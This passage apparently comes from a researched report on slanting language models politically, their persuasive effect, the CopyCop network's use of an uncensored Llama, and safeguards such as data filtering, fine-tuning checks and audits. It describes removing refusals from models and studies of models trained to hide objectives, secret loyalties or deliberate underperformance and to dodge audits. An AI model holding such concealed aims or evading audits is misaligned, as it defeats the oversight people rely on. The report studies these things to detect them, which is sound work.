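Fisher and colleagues tested a slanted assistant that people consult for information, whereas in the trials above the model's task was to win an argument. Their participants were 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked with a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants asked it about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money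 between four services, and the model commented on their plan.

Participants shifted their budgets towards the model's slant even when it opposed their own politics. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

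Three of the eight comparisons with the neutral model showed no significant effect on opinions. In one, Republicans already agreed with the conservative model, so it could not shift their opinions much. In the other two, the liberal model did no better than the neutral one, which had also moved people in a liberal direction.

Later trials also have mixed results. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from a political stance, and their attitudes shifted significantly. From reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that moderates who were open to argument were the easiest to convince, while people with more extreme views may have become more entrenched. The clearest null result is in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), where Argyle, Busby and colleagues found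 that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor making it interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring adds little, but in their much larger sample a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a written message.

In the trials by Fisher and colleagues and in the 2025 chatbot study, the slant came from instructions rather than the kind of training Graham and colleagues used. Readers see only the text, so a trained model that wrote the same answers should have the same effect. But Graham and colleagues' trained models were slanted in less controlled ways, and none of these trials measured how people respond to them.

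### From a trial to public life

People in the trials had a reason to be attentive because they were paid, and the researchers had screened out anyone who wouldn't write a few coherent sentences. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, so the average of seven turns suggests some real interest, but they had already sat down to do a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their findings, because the long, fact-filled conversations that had the largest effects may also be the hardest to get people to have voluntarily.

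The trials also randomly assigned people to models they might not have picked. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) let participants choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. The left-leaning one attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning one attracted 64.2% of conservatives. An openly slanted chatbot would therefore reach mostly people who already agree with it, whose views have the least room to shift. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. A chatbot that hides its slant could avoid this problem if it can attract users.

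Much of the effect also fades. The first experiment included a follow-up after one month:

| | Immediately | After one month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Written message from GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 |

A shift of 3 points from a nine-minute chat is still notable, but by then the conversation had lost nearly all its advantage over the written message, which is much cheaper to deliver. The follow-up did not cover the small model with reply selection. If that model's effect faded at the same rate and one adult in a hundred talked with it, the population's average opinion would move by about 0.09 points at first and 0.03 a month later.

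Nobody argued the other side in these experiments, whereas a real campaign has opponents. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on how opposition changes the effect. In that study, GPT-4.1 talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the persuasive effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, but a warning is weaker opposition than a rival argument, and corrections may hold up differently from propaganda. In Fisher and colleagues' trial, participants who noticed the model's slant on their own changed their views just as much as those who didn't.

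The largest trials took place in the UK. Their participants were not a representative sample of the population, although weighting the data on model size to match the census by age, sex and education hardly changed the results. The basic effect also appeared in the American trials, but these provide little evidence about countries where people speak other languages or are less familiar with chatbots.

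People's ratings can also change without their behaviour changing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this with eight real UK petitions. Participants talked with a leading AI model that urged them to sign one, and the conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour. But signing a petition takes little effort. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that political scientists have long found votes much harder to influence.

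## Recorded use outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, evidence about altered models comes from security companies, journalists and counts of files on public websites. This evidence shows far more about what people publish than about how they trained the model that wrote it. Investigators did learn something about the model used by CopyCop, a Russian influence network also known as Storm-1516, partly because its operators were careless.

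### CopyCop's websites

CopyCop created at least 300 websites between January and September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Most posed as local news outlets, including at least 141 in France, and some posed as political parties or fact-checkers. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. It believes he works with the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

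The network uses the sites to plant false stories, mostly about politicians who support Ukraine. One article claimed that the French government had sold its controlling stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian minister. The operators also fill the sites with ordinary news so they look like real outlets. A language model almost certainly rewrites these articles from legitimate sources. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried an original fabrication or been mentioned on social media by the time of the report, and the rest had only republished rewritten news.

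The model mostly produced filler. The damaging stories relied on forged documents, deepfake videos and staged interviews with supposed whistleblowers, and Recorded Future thinks the think tank and sometimes Dougan himself prepared them. A model that rewrites news only has to follow an instruction to add a slant, whereas the models in the training experiments had to lean to one side without any instruction.

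### What investigators saw, inferred and heard

The most direct evidence is leftover model output in the articles. One article included a note offering to return the rewritten text as JSON, a data format, and stating that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. Another, about a supposed Russian plan to retaliate against Ukraine, ended with a remark that the tone was "objective and factual".

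Investigators also saw parts of the system that produced the articles. In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan displayed the login page of a program for chatting with models on one's own server. In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that called software for running models locally.

From these traces, Recorded Future infers that the network very likely runs its own models rather than relying on a commercial service. It also thinks the model is probably an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, altered to remove its refusals. The evidence for this particular model is weaker, consisting of Dougan's mention of an "uncensored" Llama and the January 2023 date. The closest candidate's knowledge ends in March 2023. Because models often get this date wrong, the closeness of the two dates is weak evidence for the candidate, and the gap between them doesn't rule it out.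 Recorded Future then named the two most popular altered versions, but popularity is only a rough guide to what one operator downloaded.

The evidence about the model's values comes from Dougan's own statements. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and called for training models "from the Russian perspective". He also said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune Western models on them. Recorded Future gives no evidence that TASS agreed or that any such training took place. If it did, the model would have learned by imitating journalists, not from AI feedback.

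Dougan's complaint illustrates the difference between removing a model's refusals and changing its preferences. He already knew of a Llama model that no longer refused requests, but apparently still objected to the slant of Western models.

Recorded Future suggests that removing the refusals may also have caused the errors, since such changes can make a model worse at following instructions. Other leftover text shows that the operators struggled to get properly structured output. But an unmodified model of this size can make the same mistakes, and a simple search for phrases such as "knowledge cutoff" would have caught some of them before publication. The errors are better evidence of poor checking than of any particular kind of training.

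### How small an actor CopyCop is

A hobbyist could afford to run the model CopyCop probably uses, but the rest of the operation is larger. Recorded Future cites findings by the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury that the GRU helped pay for Dougan's model servers.

In November 2026, journalists examined data that hackers had taken from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed his activity. In 2022 and 2023, an associate whom earlier media reports had linked to the GRU regularly sent him proof of payment for running his fake websites.

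Little of the money seems to have reached Dougan. Lyndell (2026) reports in *Johnny on the spot* that he worked for virtually nothing. In 2022 he needed to show about $2,000 in a bank account to get a Russian residence permit, and a friend had to send him part of it. The two accounts are compatible if his backers paid for websites and servers but not for his time.

The network remained active in 2026. Hock reports that it tried to stir up voters before state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia*, the network very likely impersonated media organisations three times between 24 June and 13 July to attack a new data centre in Armenia. One fabrication warned of an imminent earthquake.

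CopyCop may well lack the money to train a large model from scratch, so it could count as a small actor in that narrow sense. But it has a state sponsor and a group of influencers who spread its stories, and the earlier cost estimates suggest that finding an audience is the expensive part. A hobbyist would find it much easier to use the same model than to reach as many people.

### Counts of altered models

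Hugging Face, the largest public host of open-weight models, offers thousands of models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched the site for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" and found 8,608 repositories (folders in which people publish models), about 0.4% of the more than 2 million on the site. Users had downloaded these 8,608 repositories 43.1 million times in total, slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular unaltered model. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times.

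A larger survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues at the company 10a Labs, 2026), identified 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also identified 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52% of those copies. About 89 originals appeared each month until late 2025, when somebody released a tool that could remove a model's refusals with a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

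The most recent figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. It reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models had tags indicating that somebody had removed their safety filters.

| Source | Period or date | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to 9 September 2025 | Repositories that matched a keyword search | 8,608 |
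| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with certain tags | More than 6,500 |

The drop from 8,608 to 6,500 doesn't mean that altered models became rarer, because the searches used different terms. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay" and "unlock", which may describe models that still refuse harmful requests. Garcia and colleagues had an AI model sort their results, and it rejected about 30% as irrelevant, but nobody checked its decisions by hand.

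### Why the counts say little about values

These counts include models whose publishers advertise that they do not refuse requests. To test such claims, Sokhansanj gave 20 altered models and five ordinary ones 50 unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation. The altered models complied with 80.0% of them on average and the ordinary models with 19.2%. GPT-5 classified the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time on whether a model had complied.

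This test shows that the models will write disinformation on request, but not which side they would take if a user asked an ordinary question about an election. The developer of one widely used tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool only "turns a model into an answering machine."

That description may be slightly too simple, since removing refusals can by itself shift a model's measured stances. Some of the role-playing models in Sokhansanj's count may also have learned a new character. But he did not count those models separately or measure any model's stances.

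The counts also don't show how often people use preference data. Garcia and colleagues list DPO among the methods for removing refusals. In each pair, the chosen answer would comply with the request and the rejected one would decline. An AI judge could supply the labels, and *GRP-Obliteration* showed that a judge's scores alone can be enough to remove refusals. Such training would use AI feedback, but it would only need to teach the model to prefer complying. The published descriptions of 21% of the original models don't indicate which method was used.

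*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses of altered models, collected 1,309 training datasets associated with such models. Researchers could search them for pairs whose chosen answers consistently favour one ideology, which would be direct evidence that somebody was trying to instil it.

### What people build with altered models

Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use these models. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The AI classifier labelled a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious, meaning that they were intended for hacking, fraud, malware or some other use that depends on the lack of safeguards.

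The collection included 257 cybersecurity tools and nine programs dedicated to generating malware. According to Garcia and colleagues, the makers of these programs took existing altered models and, without training them further, added the malicious part through instructions, connections to other software and interface design.

Criminal chatbot services worked in a similar way two years earlier. *Malla* (2024), a study of such services, found that vendors often resold access to existing models that did not refuse requests. The two from OpenAI wrote better malicious code and phishing messages than the two open-weight models in the comparison. These users seem to have cared more about a model's competence than about any disposition it had.

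The market for models without refusals also includes lawful businesses. The AI service Venice.ai commissioned an altered version of a model from the French company Mistral and reports that it refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people have since published 73 repackaged copies. Venice.ai advertises the model's low refusal rate, and customers who want a political slant still have to ask for one.

### Models adapted openly for a community

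People also adapt open-weight models to serve a particular language or country. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared two such models, both openly published by their makers, and found that the one made for Russians rejected Russian propaganda more firmly than the one made for Ukrainians.

The researchers started with Google's Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, and three models that other developers had built from it: Lapa, for Ukrainian speakers; MamayLM, made for Ukraine by the Bulgarian institute INSAIT; and Saiga, for Russian speakers. They asked about ten disputed claims, such as that Ukrainians and Russians are one people and that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. For each claim, the model had to divide 100% between a position consistent with the accepted historical record and the Russian government's version.

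In Russian, and with instructions to weigh the arguments carefully, the models gave these average probabilities to the accepted position:

| Model | Average over ten claims |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (the starting model) | 70% |
| Lapa (Ukrainian) | 50.5% |
| MamayLM (Ukrainian, from Bulgaria) | 77.5% |
| Saiga (Russian) | 78% |

The gap between Saiga and Lapa was widest on the claim about a Nazi regime, where Saiga gave the accepted answer 95% and Lapa gave it 30%. Both models listed similar facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right. Saiga then dismissed the opposing arguments as propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate historical arguments. Averaged over the ten claims, the two models were 15 points apart in English, 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian.

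Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's training data was mostly literature and everyday Ukrainian, with little political argument, and that Saiga's Russian texts may have included journalism that disputes the government's claims. This is a guess, because they did not examine the training data. If they are right, the models acquired their stances by accident, as other models did from WildChat and Alpaca.

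The percentages are somewhat suspect. On the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, Gemma wrote in Russian that the evidence for two distinct nations was much stronger, then gave the two-nations position only 35%. When asked the same question in a casual style, it gave 75%. MamayLM scored well above the four-model average in the careful format but almost exactly at the average in the casual one. Each question was asked five times, but the settings removed all randomness, so the identical results add no evidence.

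These findings are consistent with the training experiments. Bhatia and colleagues changed stances reliably by choosing pairs of answers that took opposite sides, and nothing suggests that the makers of Lapa or Saiga selected their texts that way. The comparison shows that a model's label is a poor guide to its values, so anyone who wants to know whether a public model carries an ideology has to test it. It also shows that training on texts from the right country isn't a reliable way to instil an ideology. Dougan's plan would have faced the same risk, although TASS articles follow the government's line more closely than a general collection of Russian writing would.

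### Why value training could go unrecorded

Recorded Future's account of CopyCop gives no sign of preference training, and the malicious tools that Garcia and colleagues describe got their purpose from instructions. Someone may still have used AI feedback to give a model extremist or deceptive values. As WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out, the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their own copies. People who train LoRA files at home don't have to publish them, and unpublished files don't appear in any count.

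A model's output is unlikely to reveal that it was trained to slant articles, because a slanted article looks the same whether the slant came from fine-tuning, an instruction or a human editor. Investigators learned about CopyCop's model because the operators published its mistakes and one of them discussed his methods publicly. A more careful group with a newer model might leave no such evidence.

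Poor visibility also distorts the comparison between prompting and training. A company that runs a commercial model can look for abuse on its own service, so it finds people who rely on prompts. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted Russian and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT and fake journalists to plant propaganda in media around the world (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). OpenAI rated their severity at 4 and 5 on a six-point scale. No company can compile a similar report on privately trained models, so prompting would dominate the record even if both methods were equally common.

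Still, prompting is probably more common than fine-tuning. A propagandist who controls every request can put the slant in the instructions at almost no cost and change it the next day. On Graham and colleagues' economics questions, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. A commercial service also offers a stronger model than an altered Llama with 8 billion parameters. Using one risks detection, but a propagandist can avoid this by downloading a model without refusals and prompting it in private, as CopyCop apparently did.

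Propagandists can also try to influence other people's models. Recorded Future warns that large quantities of pro-Russian articles may end up in search results and training data, and that popular assistants could then pick up the articles' claims and repeat them to users. Dougan described this as a goal in January 2025. Recorded Future doesn't measure whether it has worked.

Demand may also be low. Fine-tuning mainly suits someone who wants other people to use the model, but the people in WNYC's report wanted models for their own use. Several said they had generated pornography with altered models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack. These users wanted answers that an ordinary assistant would refuse. The man in the chat room already had an ideology and didn't need a model that shared it.

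Researchers could get better evidence about published models by giving the 550-question stance test from *Value Drifts* to each of the 3,471 original altered models and to the models they came from. With five 300-token answers per question, each model would produce about 825,000 tokens. At the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier, writing and judging the answers would cost about $3.30 per model, or roughly $11,500 for all the altered models. Loading thousands of models and testing the ones they came from would add to that cost. A model that differed from its source by much more than other altered models do would be worth a closer look. Researchers could not test models that their owners keep private.

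## Tests of safeguards and audits

Four parties could notice or stop an attempt to train particular values into a model. The developer of the original model controls what it learns before release. The company behind the teacher model receives the requests for training examples. If the trainer pays for a fine-tuning service, the provider receives the dataset and runs the training. After training, a host, researcher or customer can examine the altered model.

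| Party | What it can see | If teacher and student both run on private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own training data, and the model before release | Nothing, but any protection it built into the weights is still there |
| Teacher model's provider | Instructions, prompts and answers | This party drops out |
| Fine-tuning service | The whole dataset, and the model before and after training | This party drops out |
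| Examiner of the finished model | Its answers, and its parameters if the owner publishes them | Only what the owner publishes or lets others use |

The teacher model's provider could learn the most from reading requests. In Maiya and colleagues' method, every prompt includes the constitution, so the provider would see the intended character described in plain words. But the provider first has to identify the customer. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic alleged that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, or about 670 per account. The right-leaning version of *PoliTune* needed only 5,600 answers in total, an ordinary amount of traffic for a small software company. In any case, both *PoliTune* and *Open Character Training* used open-weight teachers, which anyone can run without a provider.

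### Filtering the training data

A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, so it has to put safeguards in place beforehand. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this using biology knowledge as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and others on filtered versions.

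The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for specialist terms and passes the roughly 92% that contain too few of them. In the second, a small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it labels dangerous. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards everything the word search catches, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost about $7,900 at the rental price of $2.74 per processor per hour.

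The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the harder of two biology tests, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific biology text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards.

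This attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so computing costs would deter few people. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get. Their biology text came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt or gives the model a search tool.

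In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot filtered the training data of a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had found that the model became better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody was deliberately teaching it to hack. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed this material and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

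Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

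Two things probably explain why this filter achieved less than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it had already gone through K3's pretraining. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. Even apart from these problems, a filter at one company has little effect on what the public can obtain if other companies don't use one. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test.

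### Weights built to resist alteration

Developers can also modify the finished model, rather than its training data, so that harmful fine-tuning has less effect. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of this kind. Circuit breaking trains small LoRA matrices to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on ordinary text, but to turn it in a direction unrelated to the original on text about a forbidden subject, so that the model can't use that text. In a variant, the researchers also disturb the model's internal activity to provoke bad answers and train the model to behave well anyway.

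Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when the researchers only asked the models questions. But it failed quickly under fine-tuning, even on encyclopedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. Researchers have also consistently defeated other methods of making weights resist tampering, within several hundred training steps or fewer. These methods probably fail because they suppress knowledge without removing it, so a little more training brings it back.

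Filtering and circuit breaking work better together, because only circuit breaking stops a model from using dangerous text in its prompt. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Using resistant weights to protect a model's values would be harder still. Circuit breaking needs examples of what to block. A developer can collect examples of dangerous biology, but to protect values they would have to anticipate every ideology and persona that someone might want to instil. The defence would also have to let honest customers change the model's tone and specialise it in their field. A defence that blocked training on right-leaning economics answers might also block training an economics tutor.

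### Why filtering is unlikely to stop an ideology

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning dangerous biology because the important facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. It is less suited to blocking an ideology, which needs little specialist knowledge. Any model that can explain an election has learned what the main parties believe, and fine-tuning only has to change which side it takes.

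O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining data can suppress knowledge but not propensities, such as toxicity, willingness to attempt harmful requests and adherence to a set of principles. Their evidence comes partly from two other 2025 studies, in which researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After ordinary safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to fine-tune harmful behaviour into models from one of these studies, and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist it better than the unfiltered ones.

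The training experiments described earlier support the same view. Fifty examples of workplace advice shifted GPT-4.1's politics, though they could have taught it little new about politics. OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned when a grader gave it only scores, which contain no facts.

The attacks also differ in cost, because restoring a model's dangerous biology knowledge takes expert text, while a teacher model can write political opinions on demand. At the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier, it would cost $610 to generate 305 million tokens of ideological text, the amount of text the biology attack used. The training run on workplace advice used far less text, and 305 million tokens is nearly 11,000 times its total.

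The argument has exceptions. A small extremist movement may have its own doctrine, coded vocabulary and forged documents, and filtering these out of the training data might make its members harder for a model to imitate. However, the trainer could put the missing material in the fine-tuning examples, and the model would only have to repeat it, which is easier than reasoning about virology. Filtering can also limit the harm that an altered model does, because a malicious persona can't give useful advice about dangerous pathogens if the model knows nothing about them.

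None of these studies tested this directly. A direct test would be to pretrain two models, one with a particular movement's writing and one with that writing filtered out, and then fine-tune both towards the movement's views. If the filtered model needed far more examples to adopt them, filtering would be more useful against ideologies than current evidence suggests.

### What a fine-tuning service can check

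A fine-tuning service is best placed to detect a slant because it holds the dataset, the original model and the trained model. The simplest safeguard is to check each training example and reject those that contain threats, criminal instructions or other prohibited content. This doesn't stop the kind of data Graham and colleagues used, which passed OpenAI's moderation because each answer was defensible by itself. The model learns from what the answers have in common, which a check on single examples can't detect.

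A reviewer can learn almost nothing about a model's slant from one answer that recommends taxing consumption instead of wealth, because an economist with balanced views would sometimes write the same thing. But if that economist took the left-wing and right-wing sides equally often, 20 answers would all fall on the same side only about once in 524,000 attempts. Twenty answers on the same side can therefore be strong evidence of a slant, even if each one is acceptable on its own.

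Pooling can even reveal an intention that isn't visible in any single answer. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a model a secret intention to harm its users but told it to behave helpfully. The model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change from a cashier. Amram removed every answer in which a word search or an AI judge found a sign of the secret intention.

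The detector was a base model, which simply predicts text. Amram calculated how probable each remaining answer was after two different introductions, one describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and the other describing an ordinary assistant. The score for an answer is

log P(answer | harmful introduction) − log P(answer | ordinary introduction)

A positive score means the answer fits the harmful description better. Amram added up the scores of 30 answers and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a set of answers from the secretly harmful model scores higher than a set from an ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The base model reached 0.94. GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 when asked which kind of assistant had written each answer, and the model that had written them reached 0.36.

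Pooling works because a consistent difference adds up faster than random variation. With k answers, the total difference is k times as large, but the random variation is only √k times as large. If the answers are independent and their scores follow a bell curve, then

AUC for k answers = Φ(√k · Φ⁻¹(AUC for one answer))

Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. One case in Amram's experiments provides a check on the formula. Models told to love either owls or trains wrote sequences of numbers, and the AUC for telling the two groups apart from one sequence was only 0.62. The formula predicts an AUC of 0.95 for 30 sequences, and Amram measured 0.96.

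A service could adapt this method to compare a customer's dataset with descriptions of several ideologies. But Amram tested the method on answers from models with hidden instructions, not on datasets uploaded by customers. The method also requires someone to think of the right description in advance. It could not distinguish the secretly harmful model from a secretly friendly one when both wrote only numbers.

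Human reviewers may also miss some slanted data. Amram cites research on subliminal learning in which a model picked up another model's preference for owls after being trained on number sequences from that model, even though a reviewer reading the sequences would have seen only numbers.

False alarms are a more ordinary problem. A charity, a political party and a human-resources consultancy may each want a model that reflects its outlook. A check on the whole dataset can show that the answers lean one way, but not whether the customer has a good reason for wanting that.

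The service could also check how the data changes the model. Graham and colleagues suggest previewing the change by putting a few training examples in the original model's prompt, which costs very little. But this preview showed almost none of the shift that right-leaning economics data later caused on other subjects. Testing the trained model before handing it over should be more reliable. The 550-question stance test costs about $3.30 per model by the earlier estimate, and the service already has the original model for comparison.

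### Audits of finished models

Outside examiners usually have no access to the training data, which can be a serious disadvantage. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that audits by conversation alone mostly missed a model's hidden loyalty. Screening the training data revealed it, though less precisely when harmful examples were a smaller share of the data.

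A stance test can detect a model that openly takes one side. An audit is more useful when the model behaves normally most of the time, or when nobody knows what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective related to exploiting its rewards, then had four teams who didn't know the objective investigate the model. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

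With access to the model's internals, auditors could recover the objective using sparse autoencoders. Asking the model about it directly did not work under realistic conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a later contest in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 altered models and had an AI agent investigate them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, scepticism towards laws on AI, or a goal of making the user emotionally attached. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

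The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied openings, which the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
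| A second AI sets up conversations, and the model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activation steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model away from its usual role or wording. A model that has learned to hide a behaviour as an assistant may still reveal it when it continues a document or writes as the user. For example, one hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had a model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on the version of the model.

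The agent's tools can make a large difference. In one political example, some models argued against AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. When investigating one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, 8 of 16 when a sparse autoencoder pointed to activity related to government and regulation, and 15 of 16 with the plain-text tool.

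Other tools made the agent perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Agents with Petri's reports asked fewer questions of their own and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found. Even correct evidence didn't always help. In one case, the reports described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

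The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. Most of the slanted models in earlier sections were trained in a way closer to the second method. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from conversations and received the more effective training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

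A stronger agent would probably do better, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that theirs often failed to use good tools. However, every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so these results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. Allowing ten guesses per investigation would make such errors more likely.

### Comparing a model with its original

Most altered open-weight models start from a public one, so an examiner can often obtain both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to work out what a model had been trained on without seeing the data. They gave 10,000 ordinary texts to the original and the fine-tuned model and recorded the activity in the middle of each network. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

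difference = activity in the fine-tuned model − activity in the original model

They averaged this over all the texts. If training had no general effect, the average would be close to zero. But it contained clear information about the training data, even though the texts were unrelated to that data.

The researchers translated the difference into the words it most resembles, which for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high". They also used the difference for activation steering, which exaggerates the effect of the training. When the same model was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started promoting high-growth stocks.

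An AI agent then used these clues to guess what each of 33 models, fine-tuned from originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters, had learned. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. One fine-tuned model had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences alone, and the word "cat" appeared near the top of its list. The method can therefore detect some training data that a human reviewer would find meaningless.

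Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model trained only on examples about one subject becomes biased toward that subject everywhere. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes made the intended training less effective. Graham and colleagues similarly found that diluting their economics data weakened the political shift. A developer might mix data for good reasons, so the absence of a trace is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

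A trace also reveals more about the subject of the training than about its slant. If the difference points to taxes and markets, the model may have been trained on free-market ideology or only on material for an economics exam. The examiner would then know what to ask about and could test both models' stances on economics and unrelated subjects. None of the 33 models had been trained on a political ideology, so the method's performance on such a model is unknown.

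Auditors could use persona vectors to look for a trait instead of a subject. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, much like the differences used in activation steering. Minder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues on using such vectors to control a model's character during fine-tuning. An auditor could give two models the same prompts and measure whether the altered model's activity has moved further toward, say, sycophancy. A vector for sycophancy won't reveal a fondness for railways, so this method, like Amram's, requires a list of things to test for.

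### Screening a large collection of models

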